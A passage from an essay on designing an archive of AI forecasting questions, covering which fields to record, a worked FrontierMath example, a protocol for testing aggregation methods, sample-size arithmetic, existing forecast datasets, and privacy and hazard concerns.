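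If people and bots make the same mistake about AI, combining their forecasts can't remove it, and recalibration can make it worse. Multiplying the log odds by √3, as AIA Forecaster does, would have lowered that 5% forecast to 0.6% and worsened its log score from 3.0 to 5.1.

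## What the archive would need to contain

Most of the tests so far have run into gaps in the data. Metaculus doesn't report how many of its bot tournament's questions are about AI, AI Digest's FrontierMath median mixes forecasts from people who had seen o3's score with forecasts from people who hadn't, and the State of AI Report has no individual probabilities to combine. Organisers could have avoided most of these gaps by recording a few more details at the time, but those details are usually impossible to reconstruct later.

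### The fields

The archive should keep the exact wording of each question, with its background material and every revision. AI Digest updated the reference scores in its 2025 survey several weeks after launch. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that the late update is why some people reasoned from a top SWE-bench score of 55% when 71.7% had already appeared. If only the last version survives, those people will seem to have ignored a score they were never shown. The archive should also keep every version of the published results. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its panel report after the objections about predicted vote shares, so anyone who copied the figures before then may still be scoring them wrongly.

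The archive would need each individual forecast and its date. If it kept only a median of 40%, an analyst could score the median but couldn't calculate the mean or the geometric mean of odds. Dates matter because forecasts improve as the deadline approaches. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the community's estimate was 65.7% when 15 people had answered, and a later Metaculus page gives 42.4% from 22 people. When a forecaster changes her mind, the archive should therefore add her new forecast and keep the old one.

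Each forecaster needs an anonymous identifier that stays the same across surveys. Without it, an analyst can't calculate performance weights or check whether people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast incidents well. A bot should get a new identifier whenever its developer switches to another language model, because its past scores are then a poor guide to its future ones.

The archive would also need to record what forecasters were shown. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, but the organisers didn't know (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the score respondents saw. Adding 27 points to the correct score would have given a forecast of 72%, which is 10 points below the result of 82% instead of 20.

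*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) handles this well for simple information by saving a "freeze value" with each question, which is the market price or latest data point on the day it generated the question set. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has gone further by releasing 1,417 questions about late 2025 with enough research material to forecast them without the web. A new system can then work from the same material as an old one, with less risk of finding the answer online.

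For a benchmark question, the archive has to name the evaluator, the benchmark version and the model settings. According to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench was the best of five attempts, and they didn't count it because their rules allowed only one attempt. Epoch AI nevertheless lists it as the score after o3. Settings can also change while a question is open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that in November 2025 the evaluators gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) because models kept hitting the limit, and then reran only some of the recent models.

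The archive would need a dated copy of the page used to resolve each question, because incident counts for past years and benchmark scores keep changing. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI found faults affecting two of FrontierMath's hardest problems and adjusted several models' scores. Karger and colleagues resolve questions about data series to the latest available figure, which statisticians may revise. They also publish the history of their resolution files, so an analyst can recover the earlier answer.

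Annulled questions should stay in the archive with their forecasts, the reason for the annulment and the date of each status change. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that AI Digest's question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its framework. The organisers later resolved it as yes, which worsened the median forecasts' average Brier score on the risk questions from 0.14 to 0.26.

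The archive should link related questions so that near-copies can be kept together. At least five other public questions covered FrontierMath scores in 2025, including Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved yes, and Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters and resolved no. For each link, the archive should record whether the two questions share an outcome, a benchmark or only a subject.

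### A complete record for FrontierMath

The table fills in these fields for AI Digest's 2025 FrontierMath question. The identifiers are invented, and the rules come from Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and group | Q-0005, in the group "FrontierMath" |
| Text | "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" |
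| Rules | One answer per problem; no more computing than a human's wages for the task would buy; organisers adjust or disqualify scores inflated by contaminated training data |
| Version 1 | November 30, 2024; best score shown: 2% |
| Version 2 | About December 21, 2024; adds 24% for o3, marked as unconfirmed because its cost was uncertain |
| Forecasting period | November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 |
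| Forecasts | 353 people, median 40%; 132 valid 80% intervals; AI Digest holds the individual answers |
| Evaluator | OpenAI for the 24% starting score; Epoch AI for the outcome |
| Benchmark version | 290 private problems, dated February 28, 2025; software version probably 1.1.2 |
| Model and settings | Probably GPT-5.2; Python allowed; limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem |
| Outcome | 40.7% |
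| Status | Resolved by Eli Lifland, who also forecast |
| Resolving source | Epoch AI's results, with a saved copy from the resolution date |
| Later changes | June 12, 2026: Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five; the recorded outcome stays at 40.7% |
| Related questions | Copies on Metaculus and Manifold; the 30% and 85% questions |

A second table would hold the forecasts. These three rows are invented:

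| Forecaster | Date | Version seen | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F017 | December 4, 2024 | 1 | 10% | 4–25% |
| F017 | January 6, 2025 | 2 | 45% | 30–65% |
| F204 | January 6, 2025 | 2 | 35% | 25–50% |

If the archive kept only each person's latest answer, F017 would seem slightly more accurate than F204, and nobody would know that F017 had missed by 31 points a month earlier.

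Filling in the record reveals several problems that can't be seen from the outcome alone. The set of 290 problems is dated five weeks after the survey closed, so people were forecasting scores on a test that wasn't yet final. OpenAI had run o3 on an earlier set of 180. Epoch AI added the harder Tier 4 problems in mid-2025, and the question didn't specify whether they would count, though in the end they did not.

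Traders on Manifold also disagreed about whose score should count. OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model using its own tools, and an earlier market in the series had already paid out on that figure. One trader objected that the figure was more than double Epoch AI's score for the same model. Another, who uses the name Bayesian, defended it because the rules allowed such tools. But in November 2025, Bayesian was undecided about whether to use Epoch AI's result or the highest reported one for a separate question he had written about the best AI system.

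By the end of the year, the choice hardly mattered. OpenAI reported a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2, and on a test of 290 problems, 40.3% and 40.7% differ by one correct answer (117 versus 118). The standard error of such a score is about 2.9 points, so the outcome doesn't show whether a forecaster who said 38% was more accurate than one who said 43%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 42% needed correction or removal. Rescoring the 2025 models on the corrected test would help measure AI progress, but the archive should record the new scores in a separate field. Otherwise a forecaster's track record would change years after she answered.

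Question writers have begun to plan for such updates. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question for 2026, will use any new version that Epoch AI releases "with comparable difficulty". Somebody has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable, so the archive should record who decided and why.

The archive would also need to record who had access to the test, because a developer who has seen the problems may have an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but researchers can only make this kind of comparison if the archive stores the two scores separately.

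### A protocol for testing methods

With records like this, a test of aggregation methods could follow seven steps.

1. Register the methods first. Deposit a dated file that lists every method and its settings, the score, the main comparison, and when the forecasts count (for example, 30 days after a question opens).
2. Fit weights and other settings on earlier questions, using only those that resolved before people made the test forecasts.
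3. Test on later questions, once.
4. Keep related questions on one side of the split. If a group spans the dividing date, drop its earlier questions from the fitting set.
5. Treat missing forecasts by a stated rule.
6. Score simple baselines on the same questions, including no change, the current trend, the historical frequency and the plain median.
7. Report the uncertainty of every difference between methods.

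Step 4 would leave the archive with less usable data. If the split were at the start of 2026, an analyst could not use the 2025 FrontierMath question to set weights for a test that included the 2026 one. An analyst who only wants to forecast the same benchmarks year after year might keep the 2025 question. The stricter rule is better for testing whether weights transfer from one subject to another.

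The rule for missing forecasts can determine who looks skilled. When a language model skips a question, Karger and colleagues fill in the crowd's forecast for market questions and 50% for questions about data series. They accept that using the crowd's forecast may seem too generous, but they want to avoid rewarding models for copying prices from market websites. Neither rule would suit an archive full of rare events. Suppose a crowd gives 100 events a 1% chance each, and none happens. Someone who skips ten of them and is assigned 50% for each adds 0.025 to her average Brier score, enough to put her behind much worse forecasters. If she is assigned the crowd's forecast instead, she could skip all 100 and still beat most people.

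It would be fairer to compare each person with the crowd only on the questions she answered, and then reduce the difference if there are few of them:

Adjusted advantage = average advantage × n / (n + 50)

Here n is the number of questions she answered. An average advantage of 0.02 shrinks to 0.003 if she answered ten questions and to 0.016 if she answered 200. The analyst should register the 50, like any other setting, or fit it on earlier questions. The combined forecast for a question would leave out anyone who didn't answer it, and every method should use the same set of people.

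Forecasts of exactly 0% need a rule too, because the log score gives them an infinite penalty if the event happens. An analyst might raise them to a floor of 0.1%, which limits the penalty to 6.9, or 0.01%, which limits it to 9.2. But a floor of 0.1% also erases the difference between forecasts of 0.1% and one in a million, the kind of disagreement that an archive for AI risk should preserve. It would be better to have forecasters enter a small probability instead of zero.

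To estimate uncertainty, Karger and colleagues use a bootstrap, which resamples the data. With an archive of AI questions, the analyst should resample whole groups of related questions. The analyst draws groups at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test, then calculates the difference in performance between two methods. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the uncertainty interval. Resampling single questions would treat five questions about one benchmark as five separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

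### How many questions a test needs

In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the professionals led by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with a margin of error of 3.62 points either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a margin as small as the lead itself requires

n = 99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

Collecting 830 questions would take nearly three years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, and the bots would change in the meantime. Even with that many questions, the tournament would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.25 points. It would need about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance.

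Rare events call for a different calculation. Suppose certain events really happen 1% of the time, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. When an event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one. When it doesn't, the evidence favours the second very slightly, by 0.999 to 0.99. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence per question for the first forecaster is

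0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) = 0.01407

Evidence of 20 to 1 is ln 20 = 2.996 on the same scale. Dividing by 0.01407 gives 213, so reaching it takes about 210 independent questions on average.

The result could differ widely from that average by chance. In 210 questions, there is a 12% chance that no event happens, in which case the evidence would favour the wrong forecaster by nearly 7 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the right forecaster takes at least three events, and there is only about a 35% chance of that many. With 430 questions, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to about 80%.

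More common events are much more informative. If events happen 10% of the time, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%, about 21 questions are enough on average to distinguish them. An archive can therefore show much sooner whether someone's forecasts are ten times too low if it covers moderate harms rather than rare disasters, though the same person may be well calibrated on one and not on the other.

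Both calculations assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of m, and r is the average correlation between results in the same group, the required number grows by roughly this factor:

Inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × r

| Questions per group | Correlation | Inflation | For a margin of 1.25 points | For 20 to 1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.0 | 830 | 213 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1,330 | 340 |
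| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2,080 | 530 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4,570 | 1,170 |

For rare events the factor is only a rough guide, because outcomes may cluster in ways that a single correlation doesn't capture. Four questions resolved by the same model release have a correlation close to 1, so they count as little more than one question.

Published totals can make a test look larger than it is. ForecastBench's first comparison of people and models used 498 outcomes, but these came from 200 questions, because each question about a data series had several closing dates. A share price that is higher after 30 days will often still be higher after 90, so these outcomes are not independent.

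### What existing collections release

No existing collection has all of these fields for a large set of AI questions. The table shows what researchers can get from six collections.

| Collection | What it releases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delft expert panels | Experts' percentiles and the true answers | About ten questions per panel |
| Good Judgment Project | About 3.14 million survey forecasts and 790,000 market trades | Geopolitics, 2011 to 2015 |
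| Metaculus | Public forecast data; private data for researchers on request | Other projects need permission to redistribute it |
| ForecastBench | Individual forecasts, question text, freeze values and resolutions | Few superforecasters per question |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Sampling details, question wording and results by question | Few questions have closed |
| Bright Line Watch | Raw and recalibrated expert forecasts, bots' forecasts and reasons, question statuses | Experts answered only six focal questions |

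The Good Judgment data are the best large source for testing methods today. AFCEA, a US defence technology association, reported their release on Harvard's Dataverse, a public data repository. The counts in the table come from niplav's *Iqisa*, a software library that puts several forecasting collections into one format. The library also has about 210,000 forecasts from Metaculus's public interface, and niplav says researchers can ask Metaculus for private data. Anyone using the library for a serious test should check it against the originals, because niplav fears that it is missing some of the Good Judgment data.

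ForecastBench comes closest to the format needed. Karger and colleagues describe every field, release the data under a licence that allows reuse, and got explicit permission from Metaculus and Manifold to redistribute their questions. The human forecasts carry anonymous identifiers. In the first round, however, questions averaged only eight superforecasters each, and some had as few as three, which limits any comparison of methods for combining forecasts. The files also need checking, because one sample record, a Metaculus question about bananas, is introduced to forecasters as a Manifold question.

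The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the most relevant people and questions. Murphy and colleagues document its sampling and wording in detail. Published medians would not be enough to test aggregation methods, so the panel's value for this purpose will depend on whether outside researchers can get the individual forecasts, linked across surveys.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents forecasts from experts, Metaculus and three AI systems side by side in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The group keeps annulled and resolved yes/no questions visible "so the forecast record is complete". It dates each resolution or annulment by when Metaculus recorded it, not by when the event happened. Readers can therefore see which answers were already on record when a forecaster replied, though an event may have been in the news for days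 before Metaculus recorded it.

The group also publishes two versions of its experts' forecasts on the six focal events, the plain median and a figure corrected for the experts' usual pessimism. Keeping both is right because analysts can later test whether the correction helped and apply new methods to the uncorrected numbers.

The forecasts on the page were made at different times. One AI system produced its forecasts on June 16, the experts had until July 27, and the Metaculus figures date from August 11, eight weeks after the first forecasts. Bright Line Watch gives all these dates, so an analyst can avoid mistaking the later forecasters' access to more news for greater skill.

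### Obstacles

Persistent identifiers make an archive useful, but they also make forecasters easier to identify. Todd, for example, has published several of his forecasts for the longitudinal panel, including 32% for FrontierMath. If the panel released everyone's answers under permanent identifiers, a reader could look for the person whose answers match Todd's published ones and then see the rest of his forecasts. An expert who works for an AI company might not want her employer to know that she gives a 20% chance of catastrophe.

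Publishing two versions of the archive, one public and one restricted to approved researchers, would reduce this risk. The public version could give each person a new identifier in each survey, while the restricted version kept permanent identifiers. The organisers could also run outside researchers' code on the restricted data and return only the scores. Including written explanations in the public version would remove some of this protection, because they often reveal a person's job or writing style.

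Participants would need to consent in advance to having their forecasts and explanations shared, because consent is hard to obtain afterwards. ForecastBench's participants agreed beforehand that theirs might become public, and staff checked the text for identifying details. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* promised to share only summary statistics or anonymised data, and not to share explanations. The archive could therefore include the survey's numerical forecasts after careful anonymisation, but not its explanations.

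Some questions would be hazardous to publish. For example, a precise question about which pathogen AI will first help a novice to make could draw attention to a promising method. The archive could publish a broad description of such a question and restrict access to the exact text. It could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone edited it, so that reviewers can later confirm that nobody changed the question after seeing the outcome. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers on whether the wording was fair.

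Hashes could also help with confidential laboratory results. A company finishes an evaluation, deposits a hash of the result, and lets a panel forecast the result before it is published. The company must add a long random string to the result before hashing it. Otherwise, anybody could hash all 1,001 scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and find the match. The bigger danger is that a company might reveal only the results that make it look good. Numbering the deposits and agreeing on a release date for each would at least make missing results visible. People at the company who knew the result would have to stay off the panel.

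Cost limits the number of questions more than the number of records. If 15 experts each spent five minutes on each of 830 questions, they would need about 1,040 hours. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $104,000, excluding the cost of writing and resolving the questions. Giving each person a random subset would cost less, and random gaps are much less misleading than gaps that people choose. ForecastBench did this, assigning each person 20 of its 200 questions. But if each expert answered only a quarter of the questions, there would be far less evidence about each person, so performance weights would be less reliable. Bots can answer every question cheaply, which helps to test the software and the scoring but not to identify good experts.

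Choosing the questions may be the hardest part. Question writers prefer questions that a public number will settle, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Software can produce thousands of questions of this kind from economic and sports statistics, but many of them are trivial or closely related. An archive built this way could quickly reach 830 questions and still contain almost nothing about sabotage by AI systems, failed safeguards or loss of control.

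One remedy is to choose the subjects before anyone looks for data. The organisers could set a quota for each type of harm, ask both worried and sceptical experts to propose questions, and select some of the proposals at random. They would then have to pay somebody to measure the answers that no public source provides. The archive should also list the rejected questions and the reason for each. If most of the questions about loss of control are rejected because nobody could agree on how to resolve them, a method's good score on the remaining questions is weak evidence that it works for that risk.

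Organisers should also favour questions on which people disagree, because aggregation methods give nearly the same answer when people agree. A short trial with a few forecasters from each camp would show which proposed questions produce wide disagreement. Selecting questions this way makes the archive unrepresentative of AI questions in general, so organisers should mark the questions chosen for disagreement and include a random sample of the rest for comparison.
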